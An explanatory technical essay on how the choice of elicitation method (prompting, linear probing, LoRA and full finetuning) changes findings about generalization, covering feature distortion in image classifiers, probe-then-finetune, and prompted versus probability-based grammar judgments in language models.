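# How the choice of elicitation method affects findings about generalization in pretrained models

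## The four elicitation methods and what it means for a finding to depend on them

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a large, general dataset before anyone adapts it to a particular task. Language models learn from text by predicting the next token (a word or part of one), while image models learn from pictures, often with captions or labels. Pretraining produces weights, which are numbers arranged in large matrices. For each input, the network uses these weights to compute activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next.

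Researchers want to know how a pretrained model generalizes, meaning how it behaves on inputs that differ from those used to adapt it. Inspecting the weights does not settle this, and neither does asking the model, because a model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from answering it. If a researcher types "What is the capital of Mongolia?", the model may produce "Ulaanbaatar", or it may produce four more questions, since the web is full of quiz sheets. The four questions would not show whether the weights hold the fact. Researchers first have to set up the test so that the fact, if the model has it, shows up in something they can measure. This is easy to get wrong. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

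An elicitation method is a procedure for bringing out a pretrained model's knowledge or abilities. The four common methods are prompting, linear probing, parameter-efficient finetuning and full finetuning. They differ in how many of the model's weights they change, from none to all, and they can produce different answers to the same question. A published claim about how a model generalizes may therefore be a claim about the elicitation method, and this possibility is central to the nine cases that follow.

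### Prompting

Prompting does not change the model's weights. In zero-shot prompting, the input contains only a description of the task and the test question. In few-shot prompting, the researcher puts solved examples before the question. *The Prompt Report* (2024) reproduces a well-known illustration: an instruction to translate English to French, the pair "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", a couple more such pairs, and then "cheese" with the French left blank. Adapting a model by putting examples or documents in its prompt is called in-context learning.

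The dataset has to be small because all of it must fit in the input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically used a few dozen examples. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues used eight or ten because they had seen diminishing returns beyond that.

Researchers usually obtain a prediction in one of two ways. For multiple-choice questions, they compute the probability that the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and take the most probable option. For open questions, the model writes out an answer, perhaps after some reasoning, and researchers compare the final answer with the correct one. These two methods can give different results for the same model and prompt, so "prompting" covers more than one measurement.

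### Linear probing

A linear probe ignores what the model writes and works from its activations. The researcher runs the frozen model on a set of labelled inputs, records the activation h at some chosen layer and position (often the last token), and trains a small classifier on the recordings. For a yes-or-no property the classifier computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as yes. Only w and b change during training. In a model whose activations have 4,096 entries that makes 4,097 trainable numbers.

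With several possible labels, the probe has one such w for each and predicts the label with the highest score. For multiple-choice questions, Hase and colleagues join the question to each answer option in turn, take the activation at the final token of each, and score them all with the same w. The option with the highest score is the prediction. Training sets vary considerably in size. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on about 40,000 sentences and on as few as 400.

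A probe measures how easily a simple classifier can decode a property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the technique, stresses that a successful probe shows only that the property correlates with the activations, not that the model uses it to produce its output. Probing and prompting can therefore give different results without either being wrong, because information may be present in the middle layers but never reach the output.

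### Finetuning, in full and with LoRA

Finetuning continues training the model itself. The researcher feeds in an example, computes a loss (usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer), adjusts the trainable numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the dataset, often several times. The researcher then reads predictions from the model's output much as with prompting, but the prompt no longer needs to include examples. Classifiers are partly an exception because they often get a new output layer, which is trained along with the rest of the model. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare finetuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

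In full finetuning nothing stays frozen. Each weight matrix W becomes W + ΔW, where ΔW can be any matrix of the same shape.

Parameter-efficient finetuning trains a small number of added or selected parameters and freezes everything else. The commonest version is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It replaces W with

W + sBA

where W stays frozen and only the two thin matrices B and A train. If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B is d_out by r and A is r by d_in. The number r is the rank, and s is a fixed scale, usually a constant α divided by r. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so that at the first step the adapted model is exactly the pretrained one.

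When r = 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so the update adds s(a·h)b to the layer's output. This moves the output along the fixed direction b, by an amount proportional to a·h, where h is the incoming activation. The number a·h has the same form as a probe's score, but unlike a probe, the LoRA feeds it back into the model, where later layers can act on it. A rank-16 LoRA has sixteen such pairs of a and b for each matrix. QLoRA is the same method applied to a quantized model, whose frozen weights are stored at lower precision to save memory. Hase and colleagues used QLoRA with r = 16 and α = 32, so s = 2.

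The savings are large. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights. A LoRA on it has r × (4,096 + 4,096) trainable numbers:

| What trains | Trainable numbers | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (prompting) | 0 | 0% |
| Linear probe on one activation, without the constant | 4,096 | 0.02% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% |
| The whole matrix (full finetuning) | 16,777,216 | 100% |

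But a model contains hundreds of such matrices, and a LoRA usually adapts many of them, while a probe reads a single activation. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that a rank-1 LoRA across all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 3 million parameters. That is about seven hundred times as many as the probe in the table has, so LoRA is "parameter-efficient" only in comparison with full finetuning.

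Raising the rank brings what LoRA can express closer to what full finetuning can. Hu and colleagues point out that the two are roughly equal when LoRA is applied to every weight matrix at that matrix's full rank and the bias terms are trained as well. For the matrix above, that would take r = 4,096 and twice as many trainable parameters as the matrix itself has, so it wouldn't save memory. Even then, the two methods could produce different results, because training a product of two matrices follows a different path from training one matrix directly.

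Both kinds of finetuning can use datasets ranging from a few hundred examples to many thousands. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 to 450. When a large dataset contains more information than a low-rank LoRA can store, full finetuning has the advantage.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

A test is in-distribution when its data comes from the same source as the adaptation data, and out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source. If a researcher adapts a model to judge film reviews, testing it on other film reviews is in-distribution, and testing it on restaurant reviews is out-of-distribution. A generalization finding is a claim about how a model behaves on inputs that differ in a stated way from those used to adapt it, such as "a model adapted on film reviews also judges restaurant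 reviews well."

"In-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are relative to the adaptation data, meaning the examples in the prompt, the probe's training set, or the finetuning set. Restaurant reviews can therefore be out-of-distribution even though pretraining may well have included a million of them. The distinction has no clear sense for zero-shot prompting, because there are no adaptation examples to compare against. Whether two sets of natural text come from the same source is also always a matter of judgement. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this problem by using artificial languages, each with its own formal grammar, so that two sets of strings share a distribution exactly when the same grammar, with the same probabilities, generated both.

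### Eliciting and teaching

When finetuning raises a model's score, the training may have elicited an ability that the pretrained model already had, or it may have taught a new one. Findings about what pretraining gave the model are correct only if the ability was already there. The scores may not show which happened, because both processes can start from the same zero-shot score and improve it, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026).

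Excess description length is a proposed measure of how much information a model has to absorb during training. Each training label has a code length in bits, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label just before training on it. The measure is the sum of these code lengths over n examples, minus n times the finished model's average code length on a fresh example.

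Suppose two models train on 100 examples of a yes-or-no task, and each model's loss falls from 1 bit per label, which is chance level, to 0.1 bits. The first model's loss is 1 bit on each of the first five examples and 0.1 bits on each of the other 95, for a total of 14.5 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.1 leaves 4.5 bits. The second model improves evenly, for a total of about 55 bits, which leaves 45. The first probably only needed to identify which of its existing abilities to use, whereas the second was learning the task. According to *Bits That Count*, a companion study, the two cases differ by orders of magnitude in practice. Some of the early improvement may come from learning the expected answer format rather than the ability itself. Donoway and colleagues state explicitly that the measure still depends on the training procedure, so a different learning rate can give a different number for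 the same model and data.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, instead draw the line between eliciting and teaching at what the model could practically have produced before training. Because a language model gives almost any string of tokens some probability above zero, they define what is practical by a budget of sampling, search and training. A correct proof that turns up once in 500 attempts, for example, is within reach of a budget of 5,000 samples but not of a single sample. Training elicits a behaviour if it makes something within the budget more frequent, and teaches it, which they call creating, if the behaviour was beyond the budget. The definition is sensible, but it means the same training can count as either one depending on how large a budget is allowed.

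More flexible methods make it harder to tell whether a model already had a behaviour or learned it in training, because they can store more of the training data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) estimate that a rank-16 LoRA on a small model stores about 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, and full finetuning about 3.95. If those rates carried over to the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the LoRA could hold about 56 kilobytes of new information and the full update about 8 megabytes. Either is more than enough to memorize a few hundred answers. Kane and colleagues found that when they trained too large a share of the parameters, models that already had a behaviour and models that lacked it ended up looking alike. When they trained too few, neither kind of model changed.

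Although probes are small, they too can learn a task themselves instead of revealing what the model has learned. Hewitt and Liang observe that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that has lost no information about the input. They propose a control task that gives every word a random label, so that a probe can succeed only by memorizing. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and a high value suggests that the probe's success is partly due to the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still gives selectivity as the way to distinguish what the model has learned from what the probe has learned. Even in-context learning can teach the model something new if the prompt contains a document with facts that were absent from pretraining.

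Researchers who use finetuning for elicitation have mostly relied on small datasets to avoid teaching the model new things. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a model scores poorly on, say, Spanish instructions because the adaptation failed to carry over from English or because the model had seen too little Spanish in pretraining to do any better. They estimate what the model is capable of by finetuning it on the target data directly. They concede that this could teach it new facts and skills, so they use at most 650 examples. The limit is reasonable, but it is a convention rather than a known point at which finetuning begins to teach new skills.

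### Three strengths of agreement

Findings from two methods can agree more or less closely. For example, a researcher might use each of the four methods to adapt the same model to sort news articles by topic, then test each adapted model on unseen news articles, legal texts and medical texts.

| Method | News | Legal | Medical | Agreement with prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 90% | 85% | 78% | – |
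| Linear probing | 91% | 86% | 78% | Same size |
| LoRA | 96% | 86% | 70% | Same ranking |
| Full finetuning | 97% | 74% | 80% | Same direction |

Methods can agree on the direction of an effect, on how they rank the conditions, or on the size of the effect, and each kind of agreement is stricter than the one before. All four methods agree on direction, since each is less accurate on text that isn't news. They don't all agree on ranking. Prompting, probing and LoRA do best on news and worst on medical text, whereas full finetuning does worst on legal text. Probing and prompting also roughly agree on size. The probe loses 5 points on legal text and 13 on medical text, while prompting loses 5 and 12, and a one-point difference is about what a researcher might get by repeating a single method with a new random seed. LoRA loses twice as much as prompting on both kinds of text.

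How much the methods need to agree depends on what the finding claims. "The model does worse outside news" holds under all four methods. "Medical text is the hardest" does not hold under full finetuning. "The model scores about 12 points lower on medical text" still holds after switching to a probe, but not after switching to either of the other two methods. A method artifact is a finding that disappears or reverses under another reasonable elicitation method with the same model and data. On these numbers, the claim that medical text is the hardest is an artifact and the claim about news is not, although both come from the same experiment. The other method has to be reasonable because almost any finding will disappear under a badly applied one.

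### How a method can create or hide a finding

Disagreements of this kind have a handful of recurring causes.

1. The method cannot reach the information. Suppose the activations record separately whether a sentence is a question and whether it is polite, and the researcher wants to pick out sentences that are exactly one of the two. No single weighted sum separates them from the rest, so a linear probe fails although everything it needs is there.

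2. The method has the capacity to learn a separate solution. Someone finetunes a model on 5,000 chemistry questions to find out whether pretraining taught it chemistry, and the model learns the chemistry from the 5,000 questions.

3. The method favours some features over others. If every rude email in the training set is also long, a prompt that contains the word "rude" points the model towards rudeness, while finetuning on bare labels may settle on length. The two agree until somebody tests them on short rude emails.

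4. The researcher tuned the method badly. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best one for full finetuning, so a researcher who uses the same rate for both may conclude that LoRA generalizes poorly when it has merely learned too little. Ghosh and colleagues ask that both sides of a comparison get the same data and that each run at its own best settings.

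5. The scores are not comparable. A finetuned model might give a correct sentence a probability of 0.02 and a prompted one 0.01, but the first has different weights and the second a different input, and the gap could come from either. Ghosh and colleagues ask instead whether each model rates correct sentences above incorrect ones, a question that means the same thing for both.

A careful researcher can remove bad tuning and mismatched scores, but limited reach, spare capacity and a bias towards certain features are inherent to the methods. Disagreements that come from these properties can be informative. For example, if a selective probe detects a property that no prompt elicits, the model probably holds the information but does not use it when it answers.

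## Image classifiers: linear probing and full finetuning under distribution shift

Before 2022, researchers mostly finetuned a pretrained image network when they wanted accuracy and probed it when they wanted to know what it had learned. Finetuning was usually more accurate on in-distribution tests, and researchers usually chose it for out-of-distribution tests too. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods under distribution shift and found that finetuning was often less accurate. Much of the later work starts from the paper's explanation for this result.

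### Ten distribution shifts

Both methods start from the same pretrained network. The probe is a new output layer, or head, that takes the network's last activations, called features, as input. Full finetuning starts with a randomly initialized head. For most datasets, Kumar and colleagues tried six learning rates for finetuning and ran each three times. They chose the rate and the stopping point by accuracy on held-out in-distribution images, and used the out-of-distribution images only for the final test.

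They trained on six datasets. Finetuning won in-distribution on five of them, with an average accuracy of 85.1% against 82.9% for probing. The six datasets came with ten out-of-distribution tests, and there finetuning lost eight times:

| Test | What changes from training | Full finetuning | Linear probing | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | Sketches to photographs, paintings and clip art | 55.5% | 79.7% | +24.2 |
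| ImageNet-R | Photographs to art and other renditions | 52.4% | 70.6% | +18.2 |
| ImageNet-A | Ordinary photographs to ones chosen to fool classifiers | 27.8% | 45.7% | +17.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Photographs to sketches | 40.5% | 46.4% | +5.9 |
| FMoW | Satellite images of North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | +4.6 |
| Living-17 | Some kinds of an animal to others (black bears to brown bears) | 77.8% | 82.2% | +4.4 |
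| STL | CIFAR-10 to another dataset with the same classes | 82.4% | 85.1% | +2.7 |
| Entity-30 | Some kinds of an object to others | 60.7% | 63.2% | +2.5 |
| ImageNetV2 | Close replica of ImageNet | 71.5% | 69.7% | −1.8 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Close replica of CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | −9.6 |
| Average | | 59.3% | 66.2% | +6.9 |

So finetuning was about 2 points better in-distribution and 7 points worse out-of-distribution. The 7-point gap is an average, and most of it comes from the top three rows. Over the other seven tests, the probe leads by only 1.2 points. The top three rows all used CLIP networks, which OpenAI pretrained on images and their captions. Pretraining also mattered when Kumar and colleagues held the test fixed. On Living-17, the probe led by 4 points with a network pretrained by MoCo-v2, which uses unlabelled images, and by 11 points with a CLIP network of the same design.

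Under both methods, every one of these networks does worse out-of-distribution than in-distribution. More specific findings depend on the method, most clearly on DomainNet. After finetuning on sketches, the network scores 61% on clip art, 55% on photographs and 50% on paintings. With a probe instead, the same network scores 77% on clip art, 87% on photographs and 75% on paintings. Someone who only finetuned would report that this network generalizes better from sketches to clip art than to photographs, and someone who only probed would report the reverse, but both claims would be artifacts of the method.

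### How finetuning can spoil good features

Kumar and colleagues explain the result with a network simple enough to analyse by hand:

f(x) = v·Bx

Here x is the input, the matrix B stands in for all the pretrained layers, Bx is the list of features, and v is the head. Suppose the network trains on an example x with correct answer y, and let e = v·Bx − y be its error. The gradients of the squared error e² are

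- for the head v: 2e Bx
- for the matrix B: 2e v xᵀ

Each training step subtracts a small multiple of these. The step changes the features Bu of another input u by a multiple of v(x·u), which is zero if u is perpendicular to x. With many training examples, the features of u never change if u is perpendicular to all of them, however long training lasts. But the head v does change, and the network uses the same v for every input. Finetuning therefore fits v to the changed features of the training examples, and the network then applies it to inputs like u, whose features are still the pretrained ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

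A small example shows how much damage this can do. Each input has two entries and there is one feature, so B is a pair (b₁, b₂) and the head v is a single number. The true rule is y = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Pretraining has produced B = (0.6, 0.8), which is perfect because multiplying it by v = 5 gives the true coefficients (3, 4). Every training input lies along the first axis, so we need only one training example, x = (1, 0) with y = 3. The test input is (0, 1), and the correct output is 4.

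Linear probing fits v by solving 0.6v = 3, which gives v = 5. Its prediction on the test input is then 5 × 0.8 = 4, which is correct.

Suppose full finetuning starts from v = 0. It changes v and b₁ together, while b₂ stays at 0.8 because no training input has a second entry. The gradients are 2eb₁ for v and 2ev for b₁, so when the steps are very small, v² and b₁² grow by equal amounts and v² − b₁² keeps its starting value of −0.36. Training stops when vb₁ = 3, and these two conditions give v ≈ 1.68 and b₁ ≈ 1.78. The network then fits the training example, but on the test input it outputs 1.68 × 0.8 ≈ 1.34 instead of 4. The head grew too little for the test input because the feature also grew along the first axis, but not along the second.

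Neither stopping early nor lowering the learning rate would have helped. The head rises steadily from 0 to 1.68 during training, so the output on the test input rises from 0 to 1.34 and never comes near 4. The calculation already assumes vanishingly small steps, so a lower learning rate would not change this.

For linear networks of this form with many inputs and features, Kumar and colleagues prove that at every moment of finetuning

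√(out-of-distribution error) ≥ √σ × [ (c/√k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

In this bound, w is the true rule (the pair (3, 4) above), k is the number of features, and ε is the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones. The number σ measures how far the test inputs extend in their weakest direction, and c measures how much the pretrained features overlap with directions missing from the training data. The number φ measures the error in the starting head, with φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²|, where v₀ is the starting head and v\* is the right one.

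The proof considers a head that starts far from v\*. Finetuning leaves the features unchanged in unseen directions, so the network can do well there only if the head moves close to v\*. But moving that far also changes the features of the training inputs, so the network then makes errors on those. A second theorem compares the two methods: as the pretrained features approach the ideal, the probe's out-of-distribution error becomes negligible relative to finetuning's.

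The theory also explains why finetuning does better in-distribution. When the pretrained features are slightly off, no head can fit the training data exactly, but finetuning can adjust the features until one does.

### Probing first and finetuning second

To avoid starting from a bad head, probe-then-finetune trains a linear probe, installs it as the head, and then finetunes the whole network. In the example above, the probe's head of 5 already fits the training data, so the error and both gradients are zero and finetuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues' proof that the method works covers only perfect features, for which a probe alone would have been enough.

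Probe-then-finetune worked well in the experiments, where the features were not perfect. It averaged 85.7% in-distribution, about 1 point better than full finetuning, and 68.9% out-of-distribution, about 10 points better. It was the best method, or level with the best, on all ten shifts. On Living-17 with CLIP networks, however, the linear probe alone stayed between 1 and 2 points ahead out-of-distribution.

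Kumar and colleagues also measured how far finetuning moved the features. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for out-of-distribution images. Training a linear probe before finetuning cut both distances by a factor of almost twenty, which strongly supports the theory. The theory also predicts that features change more for the kind of images the network trained on, but support for this is weaker because the difference is only about a tenth. Brown bears and black bears have a lot in common, so training on one moves the features of the other nearly as far.

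Probe-then-finetune works less well when the task needs a feature that pretraining did not supply. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) trains a small nonlinear network that starts with 20 correct features on a task that requires a 21st. A probe cannot learn the missing feature, so it compensates by putting the wrong weights on the other 20. When finetuning begins, the head has to readjust, which distorts the features. Probe-then-finetune did well for the first epochs (passes through the data) and then got worse, ending with about as much distortion as full finetuning. Using a much lower learning rate for the inner layers than for the head avoided this, as did penalizing movement of the inner layers away from their pretrained values.

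Kumar and colleagues had tried versions of both on Living-17. These reached 80.4% and 80.0% accuracy out-of-distribution, compared with 77.7% for finetuning and 82.6% for probe-then-finetune. The two rankings probably differ because Living-17's images come from ImageNet, so pretraining on ImageNet had already taught the model most of what the task requires. Scarce data may be another obstacle. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that with little training data, finetuning a whole vision transformer often lowered accuracy, even after probing first.

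### Weak features and small shifts

The argument requires good pretrained features and a large shift, and Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of removing each. To get weaker features, they used a network from MoCo-v1, an earlier version of the pretraining method, which was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. With this network, finetuning on Living-17 was more accurate than linear probing both in-distribution (96% vs. 92%) and out-of-distribution (71% vs. 66%).

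The two-dimensional example behaves the same way. If pretraining had produced B = (0.28, 0.96), the probe would need a head of 10.7 to fit the training example, and would output 10.3 on the test input. Finetuning would output 1.65, which is much closer to the correct value of 4. The probe does worse because its large head magnifies the error in the features.

Finetuning did better than linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two close replicas in the table. Their images hardly differ from the training set, so finetuning's in-distribution advantage carried over.

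It is hard to know beforehand whether a network's features are good enough. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of cities, varying only the random seed. They finetuned each network on a new task using cities from the same region, then tested it on combinations of cities from different regions. The networks' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but their out-of-distribution accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park trained two networks that generalized poorly to reproduce the internal activations of one that generalized well, their accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to reproduce the better network's outputs left their accuracy at about 7%.

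Networks whose weights changed less in finetuning tended to generalize better in this experiment (a correlation of −0.40). Poor pretraining could explain this without distortion doing any harm, because a network with poor features has to change them a great deal to fit the task. But it can't explain a difference between finetuning and probe-then-finetune, since both start from the same pretrained network.

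### Learning rate, stopping time and other settings

Finetuning may do worse than probing because it is poorly tuned. To test this, Kumar and colleagues used the out-of-distribution images to choose the learning rate and stopping point for finetuning and the regularization strength for the probe, which no one could do in a real application. Finetuning accuracy rose from 59.3% to 61.3% and probing accuracy from 66.2% to 67.1%, so the gap shrank from 6.9 points to 5.8. Finetuning overtook the probe only on the satellite images. Tuning therefore explains a small part of the gap in these experiments.

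Training settings still affect the size of the gap. Xia (2026), in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*, found that the learning rate strongly affects how far full finetuning moves a CLIP network from its pretrained state. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, report that AdamW did substantially better than the simpler SGD on newer vision networks, especially under distribution shift. Freezing the first layer, which holds less than 1% of the parameters, removed SGD's disadvantage.

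Probing also requires choosing which layer to probe. Kumar and colleagues probed the last layer before the head. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) examines a vision transformer and finds that middle layers become increasingly useful to a probe as the new data differ more from the pretraining data. A last-layer probe may therefore understate how useful the network's features are.

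### Sound, brain recordings and language

The effect has also appeared outside vision. In *Mosquito acoustic identification at unseen recording sites*, Gong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a network pretrained on animal sounds to identify nine mosquito species from the sound of their wingbeats. Under recording conditions absent from training, a small classifier trained on the frozen network scored 0.241, and finetuning the network lowered the score to 0.215 (averages over five seeds, with species weighted equally). Both scores are poor, and they come from a single collection of recordings.

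*EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports a larger comparison on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Finetuning did worse than a probe on the frozen network in 28 of 109 conditions, but the effect depended on the pretrained network. Finetuning lowered EEGPT's accuracy in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average, and raised CBraMod's in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion but does not test that explanation by trying probe-then-finetune.

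The evidence for language models points in the opposite direction from the image findings, although researchers have applied the same argument to them. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) assumes that a random new head distorts a language model's features, and trains the model to keep generating text as a safeguard. Some results also resemble the image findings. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), classifiers trained to spot unsafe prompts outperformed a prompted language model in-distribution but did worse on two of three out-of-distribution sets. However, the prompted model was about twenty times larger, and its pretraining data may have included the test sets.

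Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, made the direct comparison. They adapted RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive, negative or neutral, and tested it on three other collections of text:

| Method | Amazon (in-distribution) | Dynasent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
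| Linear probing | 83.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| Full finetuning | 88.7% | 44.3% | 52.2% | 72.5% |
| Probe-then-finetune | 88.9% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 73.8% |

Full finetuning beat the probe on all three out-of-distribution sets, by 2 points on two of them and by 16 on the third. The most likely reason is that RoBERTa's features are weak here. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, and its last layer may not represent sentiment in a form that a linear classifier can use. The probe also trails by 5.6 points in distribution, but that doesn't confirm the explanation, because on CIFAR-10 it trailed by almost the same margin and still did better than full finetuning on STL.

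Probing before finetuning reduced the movement of the features on SST-5 from 18.4 to 1.9. Tomihari and Sato attribute part of this to the size of the head's weights, which grew more than a hundredfold during probing. With a large head, a slight change in the features changes the output a lot, so finetuning moves them less. But accuracy on the three out-of-distribution sets differed from that of full finetuning by only about a point in either direction, which is within the variation between seeds.

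## Grammar: asking a model, measuring its probabilities and probing its activations

Linguists disagree about whether language models learn grammar, and some of the evidence that they don't comes from asking the models. In 2023, for example, Dentella and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to judge sentences with uncommon constructions, and concluded that it misunderstood even common words. Hu and Levy (2023) objected in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that such prompts test both whether a model has learned the rule and whether it can report a judgement about a sentence, which they call a metalinguistic judgement. A model that fails may therefore still have learned the rule.

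Researchers can get around this by measuring the probability that the model assigns to each sentence, without asking it anything.

### One pair of sentences under both methods

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in a single feature, which makes one of them grammatical and the other not. One of Hu and Levy's examples is "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied."

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Both sentences start with "Every child", so that part cancels when we compare them. Suppose that after "Every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 0.03 and "have" a probability of 0.0006, and then gives "studied" the same probability in both sentences. The grammatical sentence is then 50 times as probable as the other, so the model counts as correct.

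To prompt the same model, the researcher writes "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", lists the two sentences as 1 and 2, and compares the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "1" and 0.2 to "2" when the grammatical sentence comes first, and 0.65 and 0.25 when it comes second. It answers "1" both times, so it is right half the time, which is chance level. A researcher who used only prompting might report that the model had not learned agreement between subject and verb.

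The answer "1" was slightly more probable when it was correct, though. Several later studies use this difference. They take the log of the correct answer's probability divided by the incorrect answer's, then average it over both orders, which cancels any constant preference for one position. Here the two values are ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25 and ln(0.25/0.65) = −0.96. Their average is 0.15, so the model is correct under this scoring because the average is above zero.

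### Hu and Levy's comparison

Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generations. They used four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence (384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items)
- choosing the more plausible last word, as in "The archer released the arrow/interview" (395 pairs)
- judging whether a single sentence is good English (735 minimal pairs)
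- choosing the better of two sentences (the same 735 pairs)

For each task, they compared direct probability measurements with three differently worded zero-shot prompts. The direct method nearly always scored best, and the exceptions they list come from the first two tasks, not from grammar. For every model that scored above chance, prompts that showed both sentences worked better than prompts that showed one. Direct and prompted results also tended to be less correlated the further the task was from predicting the next word.

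Hu and Levy conclude that failure on a metalinguistic prompt does not prove that a model lacks a rule. Their conclusion undermines only negative findings, since a model that reliably picks the right sentence when prompted must have some information that distinguishes it from the wrong one.

### Larger and newer models

The gap reverses in large models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, using eight prompts and 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Models below 70 billion parameters did better when measured by direct probabilities, and those with 70 billion or more did better when prompted.

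Most models were accurate under both methods, but the methods often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. If prompted answers were reports of a model's own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. Song and colleagues found no such advantage once they accounted for how similar the models were. A model's prompted answers predicted the probabilities of a nearly identical model, trained from a different random seed, about as well as its own.

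Prompting can also give much better results than measuring probabilities when the text is unusual. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families on emphasis. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", the sentence "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. Every model scored above chance when measured by its probabilities, and the small models did worse when prompted. The larger Gemma models, however, did clearly better when asked to choose between the two sentences, with the 31-billion-parameter model reaching 95.3%.

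Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely write capitals or bold text unless something calls for it, so the probabilities of such sentences are a poor guide. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols instead. Probabilities lost more accuracy than the choice prompts did, and a choice prompt did significantly better than probabilities in 12 of 34 cases, up from 5. Prompts that asked for a yes or no about one sentence at a time fell to about chance, so someone who used only those would have missed the ability.

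Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, put numbers on the gap for 19 open models and 1,444 minimal pairs. These are the average accuracies:

| Rule | Probabilities | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb agree | 95.1% | 83.8% |
| Adjective and noun agree | 86.9% | 78.5% |
| Numeral and noun agree | 84.5% | 75.6% |
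| Ukrainian phrase, not one copied from Russian | 77.3% | 68.1% |
| Right case after a verb | 76.8% | 64.8% |
| Special form of a name when addressing someone | 15.3% | 32.5% |

Scores are 8 to 12 points lower with prompting on the first five rules, but the order of all six is the same under both methods. The negative finding in the last row, that the models usually prefer the wrong form, also holds under both methods. The size of this preference is less certain, because the correct form tends to have more tokens and every extra token lowers a sentence's total probability. Dividing each sentence's log-probability by its number of tokens raises the average score from 15.3% to 32.3%. For Lapa 12B, a model with additional training on Ukrainian, the score rises from 56% to 95%.

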